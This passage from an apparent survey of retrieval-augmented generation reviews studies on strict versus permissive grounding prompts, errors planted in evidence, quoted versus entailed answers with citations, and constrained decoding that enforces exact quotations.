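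Another of Canedo's experiments, which paired each question with the facts for a different question, is closer to a failed search. F1 was 0.005 under the strict prompt and 0.231 under the permissive one, compared with 0.579 and 0.627 with the right facts. The permissive score came almost entirely from the models' memory, since it was 0.551 on questions that they could answer unaided and 0.006 on the others. So when a search fails, a strict prompt loses answers that the model could have given from memory. Few such answers would be lost on questions about a company's private data.

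Irrelevant facts did little harm under the strict prompt as long as the right ones were also there. Canedo kept the triples that lead to the answer and replaced the rest with triples from an unrelated question, which made about half the prompt irrelevant. Across the four models in this test, F1 changed by only 0.003. A strict system therefore seems to depend much more on whether the search finds the answer than on what else it returns.

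### The finding that Canedo retracted

Canedo's first analysis compared models given the facts and a strict prompt with models given neither. The facts appeared to help on one- and two-hop questions but to lower F1 by 0.082 at three hops and 0.338 at four. Canedo took this as evidence that facts written out as text interfere with multi-step reasoning.

The comparison changed both whether the models had the facts and whether they could use their memory, since only the models without the facts were allowed to. Their memory was good on the harder benchmark, where the models scored 0.427 without the facts and 0.270 with them. When Canedo gave both groups the strict prompt, the facts raised F1 by 0.809 at one hop, 0.521 at two and 0.268 at three. The gain of 0.147 at four hops was not statistically significant, with only 12 questions. Canedo retracted the original finding.

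This mistake is easy to make because someone who deletes the facts from a prompt will naturally also delete the instruction to use only those facts. Fasolino's test of a Llama model, described earlier, also changed both at once, so the model's lower accuracy with retrieved passages reflects the combined effect of the passages and the instruction.

Using a strict prompt both with and without facts makes almost any facts look valuable, because the baseline hardly answers anything. A developer deciding whether to add retrieval would learn more from comparing the model with facts to the model answering freely. Under the permissive prompt, facts made no measurable difference on three-hop questions and lowered F1 from 0.545 to 0.425 on four-hop questions. However, the baseline again used the third prompt, and the facts contained the answer for only 4 of the 12 four-hop questions. It remains unclear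 whether correct and complete facts can hurt a model that may also use its memory.

### How the scorer reversed the result

Canedo found that when the supplied facts were correct, the strict prompt's effect on F1 depended on how responses were scored. Each prompt was run on all 125 questions with all six models. On the same responses, the strict prompt lowered F1 by 0.045 (95% confidence interval 0.007 to 0.075) under one scoring method and raised it by 0.039 (0.007 to 0.079) under another. Both effects were statistically significant (p = 0.005 and p = 0.041).

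The reversal came about as follows:

1. The strict prompt required a line beginning "Answer:". The permissive prompt required no format, so models generally replied in prose.
2. The scoring program first looked for an "Answer:" line. It always found one in the strict responses, but often not in the permissive ones.
3. If there was no such line, a fallback routine tried to extract the answer from the prose. It rescued 76 responses, all of them permissive. This added 0.085 to the average permissive score and nothing to the strict one.
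4. With the fallback on, the permissive prompt therefore came out ahead. With it off, a response such as "The university is in Seoul" scored zero even if it was correct, and the strict prompt came out ahead.

More questions would not have solved the problem, because a p-value accounts for chance variation between questions but not for a scorer that treats the two conditions differently. With the fallback off, the scorer is clearly unfair to the permissive prompt because it marks correct answers wrong for their layout. The result with the fallback on may also be wrong, since Canedo had not checked whether the program reads prose as accurately as it reads answer lines. Canedo reports that this scorer can't measure how much the restriction hurts performance.

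The scorer also affected whether the strict prompt seemed harmful only when the model had useful knowledge to suppress. With the fallback on, the prompt made almost no difference on questions that the models couldn't answer unaided and lowered scores by 0.127 on those they mostly could, which fits that explanation. But with the fallback off, it raised scores by 0.090 on the first group and lowered them by a statistically insignificant 0.024 on the second.

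The evidence was also incomplete for some questions, which even a perfect scorer would not have fixed. The supposedly correct facts contained the full answer for 76 of the 82 LC-QuAD questions, but for only 16 of the 43 from QALD. For a question about where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, they included triples about Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond. A model that follows the strict prompt can't answer from those triples, while a model given the permissive prompt can still use its memory. With the fallback on, the strict prompt's entire apparent disadvantage came from QALD, so some of it probably reflects missing evidence.

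### What a valid comparison needs

Canedo lists three changes that a valid test would need. Researchers should check the scorer on a separate set of responses to confirm that it handles both formats equally well. The permissive prompt should ask for the same structured output as the strict one. The test should also separate the effect of the restriction from that of the requirement to list evidence, using four prompts that cover every combination of the two.

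The last change matters because format alone can affect accuracy. In another experiment, Canedo required models to list their evidence before answering instead of afterwards. Faithfulness, measured here as the share of cited triples that were among the supplied facts, rose by 0.028, while answer F1 fell by 0.021. That drop in F1 came only from changing the order of the response, and it is about half the size of the disputed effect of the strict prompt.

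### Comparisons with the same answer format

A multiple-choice test avoids the parsing problem because every answer is a single letter. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on 959 questions, each with four possible answers and an "Insufficient information" option. They compared a neutral prompt, which had no instructions on how to use the passages, with a strict one. In the strict prompt, they told models to use only evidence about the exact entity, time and conditions in the question, not to correct that evidence from outside knowledge, and to choose "Insufficient information" if the evidence was insufficient or conflicting.

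With a single passage that stated the correct answer, accuracy fell from 98.7% under the neutral prompt to 91.3% under the strict one. Abstentions rose by only 0.6 percentage points, so over nine-tenths of the loss came from models choosing wrong answers that the passage didn't mention. Two Qwen3 models scored 77.9% and 81.3%, while the other four models scored between 93.0% and 99.4%. The loss seems to have come from the long instruction confusing particular small models, rather than from the restriction itself removing useful knowledge. However, the prompt combines several rules, which Wang and colleagues didn't test separately.

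The strict prompt had a much larger effect when the passage was true but about the wrong thing, such as California's minimum wage in 2016 when the question asked about 2015. Wang and colleagues examined the questions that each model had answered correctly without any passage:

| Response when the only passage is about the wrong entity, time or place | Neutral prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
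| Correct answer | 56.8% | 7.0% |
| Wrong answer suggested by the passage | 29.3% | 15.1% |
| Abstention | 12.2% | 77.9% |

The strict prompt roughly halved the errors suggested by the passage, but it also eliminated about 50 correct answers per 100 questions. The models were mostly following the prompt, which required them to abstain. The loss would be smaller on ordinary questions, because the sample includes only questions that the model had answered correctly from memory. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses. In a check on 200 questions, models repeated only 62% of their correct unaided answers under all three orderings of the options.

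Two smaller comparisons found almost no difference between prompts. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter model on 200 questions with retrieved passages. The model answered 24 correctly when told to answer from the passages, and 25 when told to use them only if they helped and otherwise rely on its own knowledge. Without any passages, it answered 39 correctly. When the passages lacked the answer, accuracy was 3.8% under both prompts, compared with 10.0% without passages. The passages seem to have made this model less able to use its own knowledge, even when the prompt allowed it. Pandey required an exact match with the reference answer, though, so wordier answers may account for part of the drop.

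Palnikov and Gavrilova (2026), in *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation*, compared a neutral prompt with one that demanded answers based strictly on the retrieved text. On 785 questions about the Kubernetes software, their best model scored an F1 of 0.617 with the neutral prompt and 0.623 with the strict one. A model judge rated 81.8% and 82.2% of the answers as well grounded, respectively. They had already trained this model to answer from documentation, which may be why the strict prompt made little difference. The best F1 scores are the same to three decimals across five search methods, which is odd if the methods returned different passages.

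### When the evidence contains an error

Evidence can also be wrong, and a strict prompt may then stop the model from correcting it. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RAG-Stress* by altering one statement in a passage. In an invented example from the paper, the place where the Aster Institute was founded changes from Northbridge to Southbridge, while the question and the rest of the evidence stay the same.

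Their strict prompt told the model to treat the documents "as the primary source of truth" and to answer even if the documents seemed mistaken. Their soft prompt told it to "prefer your own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts". The strict prompt gives the documents priority, whereas Canedo's forbids using any other source. Both of their prompts asked for the same answer format, a short phrase or a single name.

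Zhou and colleagues ran 15 systems on three question-answering datasets, with fixed evidence instead of live search. They used two main measures. Clean accuracy is the share of all questions that a system answers correctly with the unaltered passage. The misleading rate covers only the questions that the system answered correctly with no documents at all:

misleading rate = answers that switch to the planted error / questions answered correctly without documents.

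This excludes questions that the system would have got wrong anyway. An answer that mentions both the planted error and the correct answer does not count as misled.

The table shows the results for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, averaged over three positions of the altered statement within the passage.

| Systems | Clean accuracy, strict | Clean accuracy, soft | Misleading rate, strict | Misleading rate, soft |
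|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven commercial or large models, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 90.3% | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Four open models of 7–9 billion parameters | 79.0% | 78.5% | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Four models trained to use search | 83.2% | 83.3% | 48.0% | 37.6% |

When the passage was right, the choice of prompt made almost no difference on average, though individual systems varied by several points in both directions. This is some of the best available evidence on the question Canedo could not answer, but it concerns a less restrictive instruction and very short answers. The test cannot show whether a strict prompt makes a longer answer less fluent or less complete.

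When the passage was wrong, the strict prompt made systems adopt the error more often than the soft prompt did. Averaged over all systems, the difference was between 10.9 and 13.5 percentage points on the three datasets. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, correctly answered "Tomb Raider" without documents. Given the altered passage, it kept that answer under the soft prompt but switched to "Uncharted" under the strict one. All 15 systems also adopted the error more often under the strict prompt on medical exam questions in English and Chinese. In English, GPT-5.6 adopted it 21.4% of the time under the strict prompt and 9.8% under the soft one.

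The gap remained in both checks of the result. In the first, human reviewers found that 88.1% of 1,000 sampled altered passages met all their criteria, including that the passage supported the planted answer and read fluently. Using only those passages widened the average gap slightly, from 12.3 to 12.8 points. In the second, which tested two models with reworded prompts, the gap was between 7.8 and 11.6 points.

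In a separate test of two 8-billion-parameter models on 500 questions, Zhou and colleagues examined whether a strict prompt helped the models use good evidence to correct their mistakes. On questions that Llama had got wrong unaided, an accurate passage led it to the right answer 72.4% of the time with the soft prompt and 70.4% with the strict one. For Qwen, the rates were 72.9% and 73.0%. Neither difference was statistically significant. On questions the models had got right unaided, the strict prompt increased adoption of planted errors by 14.0 percentage points for Llama and 9.7 for Qwen.

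RAG-Stress has no neutral prompt, so it can't show whether the strict wording causes errors or the soft wording prevents them. *MisleadQA* suggests that much of the difference comes from the soft wording preventing errors. When the only passage was false, Wang and colleagues found that models chose its wrong answer 75.4% of the time under the neutral prompt and 69.4% under the strict one. The models followed the passage by default, and the strict prompt's instruction to abstain when unsure may have helped slightly. The two studies used different models and question formats, but developers probably shouldn't rely on leaving out a strict instruction to protect against false evidence. Explicitly permitting the model to overrule the documents seems to help more.

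How much this matters depends on how often the evidence is wrong. Suppose that one passage in 50 contains an error about the answer and the model already knows 80% of the answers. Given the 12-point gap for the large models, a strict prompt would add about two wrong answers per 1,000 questions (0.02 × 0.80 × 0.12 ≈ 0.002). For a well-maintained set of documents, that may be acceptable in exchange for answers that readers can check. The number would be much higher for an archive full of outdated pages.

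The best instruction also depends on the task. *Task Matters* (2025) concludes that making a model rely more on context can help, but does harm where the model's own knowledge should take priority. Some decoding methods try to balance the two as the model generates each word. A prompt could also ask the model to report the document's claims and point out any that conflict with its own knowledge. RAG-Stress and *MisleadQA* couldn't test this, because they allowed only a short phrase or a single letter as the answer.

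## Building answers from quotations, and how readers rated them

Tests whose answers are a single letter or a short phrase can't show whether a grounding constraint makes prose clumsy or leaves readers unsatisfied. Worledge and colleagues addressed this in November 2024 by having people rate seven systems' longer answers to 480 questions. Five of the systems produced the five kinds of answer defined earlier (extractive, quoted, paraphrased, entailed and abstractive). The other two could attach citations after writing the answer.

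### How the systems made their answers

The questions came from four sets: real Google searches, searches of the same sort with "Explain to a third-grader:" in front, medical questions from consumers, and multi-step questions about people, places and films. For each question in the first two sets, Worledge and colleagues collected the top 50 Google results, cut the text into snippets of about 1,000 characters and kept the ten most relevant. For the other two, they used the passages that come with the datasets, which are supposed to contain the answer.

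The extractive system listed source snippets. For the quoted answers, GPT-4 received the snippets, some worked examples and an instruction to respond in word-for-word quotations. The prompt also split each question into sub-questions, each to be answered with a quotation.

GPT-4 then wrote the paraphrased, entailed and abstractive answers from the quotations it had chosen for the quoted answer. This shared source is the study's main strength, because no version could do better by drawing on better passages. It also means the paraphrased and entailed answers could not add a fact that the quotations had left out.

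In the sixth system, GPT-4 answered from memory, at about the length of the entailed answers, and Worledge and colleagues searched for sources only afterwards. Google's Vertex service matched the sources to individual sentences. The seventh was Google's Gemini chatbot as of August and September 2024, with a feature that looks for a source for each sentence after the answer is complete.

### What the annotators did

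The 31 annotators were crowd workers in the United States who had passed a screening test. They first rated each answer's fluency and perceived utility from 1 to 3, without seeing its citations. They then judged citation recall and citation precision sentence by sentence, counting a citation as precise if it supported at least part of its sentence.

Software timed each annotator's recall judgments. Worledge and colleagues divided each time by that annotator's average for quoted answers, so that differences in reading speed would not distort the comparison. No annotator judged the citations of two answers to the same question, because the second judgment would have been quicker.

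Ratings of fluency and utility depended on which other systems' answers readers saw. Average scores for quoted answers changed between two early rounds that included different systems, so Worledge and colleagues collected the ratings again with all seven systems in every session. This made the comparison fair, but the scores are still relative. A reader who saw only quoted answers might rate them differently.

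### Support, length and time to verify

Extractive answers scored lowest on both fluency and perceived utility, and quoted answers scored much higher. Paraphrasing made answers more fluent still, but utility rose more at the next step, when answers only had to be entailed by the quotations. Citation precision stayed between 95% and 100% for all five kinds of answer.

Citation recall fell as the answers became freer. The table shows the share of sentences that were fully supported, calculated from the study's counts of failures, and splits the rest into those with a citation and those without.

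| System | Average words | Fully supported | No citation | Cited, but not fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 90% | 7% | 3% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 89% | 3% | 8% |
| Entailed | 33 | 85% | 3% | 12% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 76% | 10% | 14% |
| GPT-4, citations added afterwards | 34 | 43% | 38% | 18% |
| Gemini | 48 | 17% | 70% | 13% |

Worledge and colleagues report an average citation recall of 43.4% for GPT-4 with citations added afterwards and 15.0% for Gemini. The small difference for Gemini probably comes from how they averaged over the four sets of questions.

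Citation recall was only about five points lower in entailed answers than in quoted ones, but the unsupported sentences in entailed answers were harder to spot. Most unsupported sentences in the quoted answers had no citation, which a reader can see at a glance, whereas most of those in the entailed answers had a citation that supported only part of the sentence or none of it, which a reader can find out only by opening the source. Sentences with these inadequate citations were about four times as common in entailed answers as in quoted ones (last column).

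Freer answers also took longer to check. Rewording the quotations increased the time to verify a sentence by over 40%, and sentences that GPT-4 wrote from memory took about three times as long as quoted ones. Freer answers still took longer when Worledge and colleagues counted only fully supported sentences, so bad citations cannot account for all of the extra time.

Part of the advantage of quotations came from the guidelines, which told annotators they could trust every quotation to be word-for-word. Annotators only had to check whether it was in context. A reader without that assurance would first have to find the quotation in the source. Software can provide this assurance by matching the quotation exactly to the source text, as the next section explains.

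The difference in checking time is also smaller when someone checks a whole answer, because entailed answers are much shorter. Among answers with a citation on every sentence, entailed ones took about as long to check as quoted ones on some sets of questions and longer on others. These fully cited answers may have been easier to check than usual.

### Why readers marked quoted answers down

Worledge and colleagues looked for faults in 144 quoted answers that scored below the maximum for utility. The table gives the share of these answers with each fault. An answer could have more than one.

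| Questions | Too wordy | Premises without the conclusion | Unsuitable style | Answer in the sources but not quoted | Sources lacked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches (40 answers) | 37.5% | 10% | 2.5% | 25% | 27.5% |
| Explain to a third-grader (39) | 43.6% | 7.7% | 71.8% | 12.8% | 5.1% |
| Multi-step (40) | 62.5% | 52.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Medical (25) | 80% | 8% | 0% | 4% | 8% |

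Wordiness was the most common complaint overall, made about just over half of the 144 answers. Source sentences usually contain details irrelevant to the question, and a quotation often has to include them. The last two columns cover cases where the search failed or the model picked the wrong passage, which a better search engine or model could fix without loosening the rule. These cases account for up to half of the low ratings on ordinary Google searches, but hardly any on multi-step questions.

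Poor fluency came mostly from quotations that did not fit the grammar of the sentence around them. Of the quoted answers that scored below the maximum for fluency, 91.4% had a paraphrased counterpart with the top score, and 98.5% had an entailed one. For utility, the figures were 65.4% and 89.6%. These percentages somewhat overstate the benefit of rewriting, because they cover only quoted answers that had scored below the maximum. Ratings on a three-point scale are noisy, and some of those answers would have scored higher if someone had rated them again.

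Some of the lost fluency may come from errors in the source passages rather than from quotation itself. The passages for the multi-step questions contain stray spaces and misplaced punctuation, such as "Dawi( 1927- 1988)", which the quoted answers reproduced. Under the guidelines, annotators were to mark down misprints. Tidying the spacing automatically would have removed these errors without changing any words.

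Choosing better sentences probably isn't enough to fix pure extraction, though. *Who wrote What Where*, by Owczarzak and Dang, cites a 2009 comparison by Genest of human and automatic summaries. When people chose the sentences to copy, judges found the results about as responsive to the request as the best automatic summaries of the time. Both were far less responsive than summaries people had written in their own words.

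### Two film directors

The question mentioned earlier, about whether two films have directors from the same country, shows what each rule allows. The films are *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*. The quoted answer consists of four quotations, which give the following facts:

1. *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* is an Argentine film that Enrique Dawi directed.
2. Dawi was an Argentine director and screenwriter.
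3. *Joy Division* is a British, German and Hungarian film that Reg Traviss directed.
4. Traviss is a British director and writer.

Everything the reader needs is there, along with both men's birth dates, but the answer never says no. It takes 54 words.

The paraphrased answer takes 84 words and still doesn't say no. It is also less accurate. It describes Dawi as known for his contributions to Argentine cinema and Traviss for his work in the British film industry, but it gives neither man's nationality, which was the only fact that mattered. GPT-4 was supposed to preserve the meaning of the quotations, but it lost that fact while making the prose smoother.

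The entailed answer is clearly the best of the three. In 22 words, it starts with "No" and names each director with his nationality. However, it cites only the first, third and fourth quotations, and only the second establishes that Dawi was Argentine. The first describes only the film as Argentine. The answer is correct and the available quotations entail it, but half of its reasoning lacks a citation, which few readers would notice.

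### Which questions gain from which freedom

Paraphrasing did not raise the perceived utility of answers to multi-step questions, but entailment raised it a great deal, as this example suggests. Medical questions followed the same pattern for a different reason. Asked how often someone with diabetes should check their blood sugar, GPT-4 answered with nine quotations, including one on putting a drop of blood on a test strip. Rewording them would not have made the answer shorter, whereas the entailed version reduced them to four sentences.

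Of these three question sets, only the third-grader questions clearly benefited from rewording alone, since few web pages are written for eight-year-olds. Utility rose again when the model could also leave out information. The entailed answer about the Episcopal Church compares it to "a big team" and says its members work together so that everyone agrees. This is easier to read than the quoted answer, but the cited quotation mentions only shared authority, and people can share authority and still disagree. The answer also omits the two houses of the church's General Convention, although the question was about the church's hierarchy.

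Simplifying is riskier than shortening, because everyday words seldom mean exactly the same as the technical terms they replace. A model that uses an everyday word can easily make a stronger claim than the source does.

### Why entailed answers kept most of their support

The model can shorten a quoted answer without making it unsupported, because quotations that entail "A and B" also entail A alone. It can also draw a conclusion, because if the quotations entail some premises, and the premises entail an answer, then the quotations entail the answer. The two most common faults of quoted answers outside the third-grader set were excess detail and missing conclusions. The model can fix both without going beyond its evidence, but the equivalence condition on quoted and paraphrased answers doesn't allow either fix.

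In practice, entailed answers lost some support because the model made mistakes. They averaged 1.9 citations per cited sentence, compared with 1.2 for quoted answers, so the model had more chances to leave one out. Worledge and colleagues reviewed 40 citations in entailed answers that annotators had marked as not supporting their sentence. They agreed with the annotators on 23, and in 14 of those the answer was more specific than the source. They thought the annotators were wrong about the other 17. Because human judgments are this uncertain, the five-point gap between quoted and entailed answers is weak evidence of a real difference.

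Quoting a source does not guarantee that it supports the answer either. Asked about the status of the right to property in India's constitution, GPT-4 quoted a statement that it is a legal right but not a fundamental one. The statement was one of the options in a multiple-choice quiz. The quoted answers had only three confirmed precision errors among the 1,383 citations sampled, and all three were accurate quotations taken out of context.

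### How much usefulness did quotation cost?

Worledge and colleagues state that perceived utility rose by "over 200%" from the extractive answers to those that GPT-4 wrote from memory. That is impossible on a scale from 1 to 3, where the average can rise by at most 200%. In their abstract, they put the increase at "as much as 200%", which would require every extractive answer to score 1 and every GPT-4 answer to score 3.

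The text gives the percentage without the two averages behind it, but there are two likely explanations. Utility may have risen *to* about 200% of its starting value, meaning that it doubled, or the calculation may have treated the lowest possible score, 1, as zero. For example, a rise in the average from 1.6 to 2.9 is an increase of 81%, but subtracting 1 from both numbers makes it a rise from 0.6 to 1.9, or 217%. Either way, the percentage doesn't mean that usefulness tripled.

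It also doesn't show how much quoting itself lowers utility, because its baseline is a list of raw snippets averaging 236 words. The failure analysis gives a better idea. The 144 low-rated answers came from a sample of 554, so about three-quarters of the quoted answers had the top utility score of 3, and the average must have been between 2.5 and 2.7. Even if every entailed answer had scored 3, the gain over quotation would have been at most 21%. The sample may not match the final round of ratings exactly, since annotators' standards shifted between rounds, but the gain from not quoting was probably much closer to 20% than to 200%.

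The utility scale also favored short answers. To give the top score, annotators had to agree that the answer was concise, and the lowest score was for answers with too many irrelevant details or no details that addressed the question. Entailed answers were 42% shorter than quoted ones, but the study didn't measure answer coverage, so it is unclear how much of the omitted text readers would have needed.

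Worledge and colleagues also did not check whether the answers that seemed useful were correct. They note that annotators might lack the knowledge to judge this, and the failures they list include some plain contradictions. One entailed answer begins "Yes" and then explains that the two places in question are not in the same country. Asked which of two directors was born earlier, Gemini gave one's birth year as 1937 but then named the other, who was born in 1956.

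People outside the laboratory don't seem to check much either. In the user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), participants hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every system tested. Satisfaction was high even with systems whose references were less accurate. Ratings like these reflect what readers like, but barely reflect how easy an answer is to verify. The 2024 annotators rated utility with the citations hidden, so they could not have taken ease of verification into account.

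### Choosing the evidence before writing

Worledge and colleagues attribute the high citation precision of their entailed answers to the order of work, in which the model selected quotations first and wrote from them afterwards. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, had introduced this approach some months earlier. Their method has three steps:

1. The model copies out the passages that bear on the task. Software finds each one in the source documents and discards any that it can't locate.
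2. The model sorts the passages into ordered groups, one for each sentence of the answer.
3. It writes each sentence from its group, with the earlier sentences in view. The passages in the group become the citation.

The result is normally an entailed answer, worded freely but with a short, fixed piece of evidence supporting each sentence. The third step matters for fluency. When Slobodkin and colleagues hid the earlier sentences from the model, about 30% of the 113 sentences they examined fitted less well with what came before, mostly because they referred clumsily to people and things already mentioned.

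They compared ordinary citing, in which the model cites whole documents as it writes, with a version of the method that merges the last two steps. An early Gemini model wrote the answers for both, and human annotators rated them.

| Task and method | Fluency (1–5) | Helpfulness (1–5) | Support | Seconds to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ordinary citing | 4.9 | 4.7 | 87.6% | 59 |
| Questions, evidence first | 4.9 | 4.5 | 94.4% | 35 |
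| Summaries, ordinary citing | 4.7 | not rated | 89.3% | 47 |
| Summaries, evidence first | 4.9 | not rated | 79.9% | 22 |

Choosing the evidence first did not reduce fluency on either task, but it lowered helpfulness by 0.2 points on questions. It increased support on one task and decreased it on the other. In the summaries, the model tended to add details from the text around the chosen passages. About 42% of the 109 sentences that annotators rejected had partial support, and the missing evidence was often in the same source sentence as the highlighted words or in the next one.

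The automatic scores showed a much larger advantage for the evidence-first method. On questions, an entailment model classified 89.3% of that method's sentences as supported, compared with 49.8% for ordinary citing, a gap of about 40 points. Human annotators found a gap of 7 points. The entailment model may have handled long documents poorly, since ordinary citing pointed to an average of 2,153 tokens of text per sentence, compared with 48 for the evidence-first method.

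### Whether the order matters

The comparison by Worledge and colleagues cannot show that choosing the evidence first keeps citations accurate, because their system that added citations afterwards also wrote its answers without seeing any sources. Its citation recall of 43.4% could be due to adding the citations afterwards, writing without sources, or both.

Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, separated the two in CAMS, a system that summarizes several news articles at once. CAMS breaks each article into individual claims, each tied to an exact quotation. It then merges equivalent claims from different articles, selects the important ones and rewrites them as a summary, labeling each sentence with the claims it came from. As a control, Guan ran the same system without the labels and used software to find citations for the finished sentences.

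Citation precision was 84% with the labels and 79% without them, so the order of work made only a modest difference when both versions wrote from the same evidence. This suggests that most of the gap in the 2024 study came from letting GPT-4 write from memory, though the tasks and measures were different. Labeling first also gave every sentence a citation. In the control, 11% of sentences had none, and the others tended to cite a single source even when they combined facts from several.

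Guan also timed three annotators as they checked 255 claims from each of three systems. When the citation was a whole document, they took 31 seconds per claim and judged 68% of the claims fully supported. They took 14 seconds and judged 82% fully supported with Slobodkin and colleagues' method, and took 9 seconds and judged 89% fully supported with CAMS. Most of the time saved came from citing a short passage instead of a whole document, which any system can do however freely it writes.

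Grounding even improved coverage of conflicts between news sources. CAMS reported 61% of these conflicts and attributed each version to a source. Slobodkin and colleagues' method reported 22%, and a model that wrote and cited in one step reported 18%, usually giving a single figure as if the sources agreed. Keeping each claim tied to its own article seems to stop the model from omitting these conflicts.

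CAMS costs about eight times as much as a single model call and adds 65 seconds per summary. By Guan's estimate, this is worthwhile for a reader who checks at least three claims. But Guan makes no claim about readability, and none of these later studies asked readers to rate the five kinds of answer side by side, so the usefulness ratings from 2024 are still based on GPT-4. Newer models may well fit quotations into sentences more smoothly and make fewer errors when rewording them, but they can't shorten a quotation or make it state a conclusion that its source doesn't.

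### What happens when the original quotation is lost

All of these systems keep a link from the final sentence to the original words of the source. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested what happens without that link. Many developers shorten retrieved passages before giving them to the model to save computing costs. Mody compared software that selects whole sentences from the passages with software that writes a summary. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model then answered 944 ambiguous factual questions from the shortened text and cited it.

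With written summaries, citation precision was 0.86 when Mody scored the answers against the summary and 0.12 when the score required support from the original passages. With selected sentences, it was 0.49 either way, about the same as with the full passages (0.51). An answer can therefore look very well supported when it is checked against a summary that another model wrote.

The drop to 0.12 probably overstates the harm. The summaries had no links to their sources, so Mody's software had to infer which original sentence each part came from, and on average it found a match for only 41% of the parts. It also required a single sentence to support the whole part, which penalizes summaries that combine several sentences. Human annotators did not check the scores. But a reader would also have difficulty finding the source sentences, since a citation to a summary doesn't show where to look in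 the original.

### Choosing a kind of answer by task and stakes

Worledge and colleagues recommend different kinds of answer depending on how much an error would matter and whether the source text is already in a usable form.

| Setting | Recommended answers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes, sources usable as they are | Extractive or quoted | Finding legal documents, reading patient histories, finding research papers |
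| High stakes, sources need rewriting | Paraphrased or entailed | Turning a doctor's conversation with a patient into notes, explaining a contract to a layperson |
| Low stakes, sources need rewriting | Abstractive | Help with wording, party ideas, slogans |

A survey they ran gives this some support. People who had used both search engines and chatbots preferred search engines for high-stakes questions, where knowing where the information came from mattered more to them. The rest is inferred from the ratings. The annotators had nothing to lose from a wrong answer, and nobody tested whether a lawyer makes fewer mistakes with quoted answers than with entailed ones.

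Quotation is most useful when the exact wording matters and the reader will check it anyway. A lawyer reading a contract clause needs the original words, and a smoother paraphrase would get in the way. Lawyers can also draw the conclusion themselves, so they lose little when a quoted answer gives only the premises.

Paraphrased answers are harder to recommend. In the study they were as long as quoted ones, took over 40% longer to check and were less useful than entailed ones, while their citation recall was only about four points higher than that of entailed answers. But requiring an answer to convey everything in the quotations also stops the model from leaving things out, an advantage the ratings could not capture. An entailed summary of a patient's visit may omit a drug allergy and still have perfect citation recall. For a clinical note, that is a good reason to accept some extra words,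 or at least to list the facts the note must contain and check for each one.

For most other questions, an entailed answer with short quotations attached seems the better default. The reader gets a direct reply and can still compare it with the original words. Worledge and colleagues also suggest mixing the types within one answer, as journalists do, by quoting the most important statements and writing the rest freely. A reply about a medicine could quote the maximum dose from the leaflet and explain in plain words how to take it. They also propose having the system choose the type of answer that suits each question, or letting users choose. An automatic choice would need software that can tell which questions are high-stakes, which is hard because a person asking about blood sugar may be managing diabetes or doing homework.

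## Forcing exact quotation during generation

A reader can rely on a quotation only if its wording is exact, and language models sometimes misquote text in their prompt. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked models to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles, computer code and random strings. The models often replaced a word with a plausible alternative or kept copying past the end of the requested passage. In a contract or an aircraft maintenance manual, one changed word can alter an obligation or a procedure. Software can prevent such changes by restricting which tokens the model can produce inside a quotation.

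### How Constrained Hybrid Decoding works

Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, designed Constrained Hybrid Decoding (CHyD) for settings where answers must match certified documents. The model writes ordinary prose but puts exact quotations in square brackets:

1. Before the answer begins, the software builds a suffix tree from the retrieved passages. This is an index that shows which tokens follow any sequence of words in them.
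2. The model writes freely until it produces an opening bracket, which starts extraction mode.
3. At each step in extraction mode, the software looks up the words quoted so far and lists every token that continues them in at least one passage.
4. It gives every other token a probability of zero, except the closing bracket.
5. Once the model produces the closing bracket, it can write freely again. It can open more quotations later in the answer.

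The software does this by changing the model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes probabilities. If l(v) is the logit of token v and F is the list from step 3, the new logit is

l′(v) = l(v) if v is in F or v is the closing bracket, and −∞ otherwise.

The probability of a token v is exp(l′(v)) divided by the sum of exp(l′) over all tokens. Because exp(−∞) is zero, forbidden tokens have zero probability, and the probabilities of the remaining tokens scale up to sum to one.

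One of the paper's questions asks for the date the Space Race began. Suppose that the passage contains the words "on August 2, 1955, the Soviet Union", that "August" appears nowhere else, and that each word, number or comma is one token.

| Text so far | Tokens allowed next | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| The Space Race began on | Any token | [ |
| … on [ | Any token in the passages, or ] | August |
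| … on [August | 2 or ] | 2 |
| … on [August 2 | The comma or ] | The comma |
| … on [August 2, | 1955 or ] | 1955 |
| … on [August 2, 1955 | The comma or ] | ] |
| … on [August 2, 1955] | Any token | when |

Suppose that after "August" the unconstrained model would give "4" a probability of 60%, "2" 30% and the closing bracket 5%. The mask removes "4" and everything else except "2" and the bracket, whose probabilities rise to 86% (0.30/0.35) and 14%. This has probably prevented a misquotation. But if the passage also mentions July 29, the model can still give a wrong answer by quoting that date exactly instead.

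The mask also doesn't determine where a quotation should end, so a quotation can be exact but stop too early or run on too long. In *When Copying Is Hard*, overruns typically occurred when the next word of the source scored only slightly higher than the best alternative. The paper's method, CopyGen, learns a small correction for these near-ties. It increased the share of passages that models copied perfectly by about 35% in relative terms and sped up generation. CHyD has no such correction, so where a quotation stops still depends on the model.

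Signé and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, CHyD is the first system for mixed answers to enforce exact quotation during decoding, although GopherCite did something very similar four years earlier. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) reports that GopherCite let the model write its claim freely, then blocked any token that did not continue a passage while the model wrote the supporting quotation. CHyD differs mainly in placing quotations inside the sentences of the answer.

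### SEMQA, NEST and pure extraction

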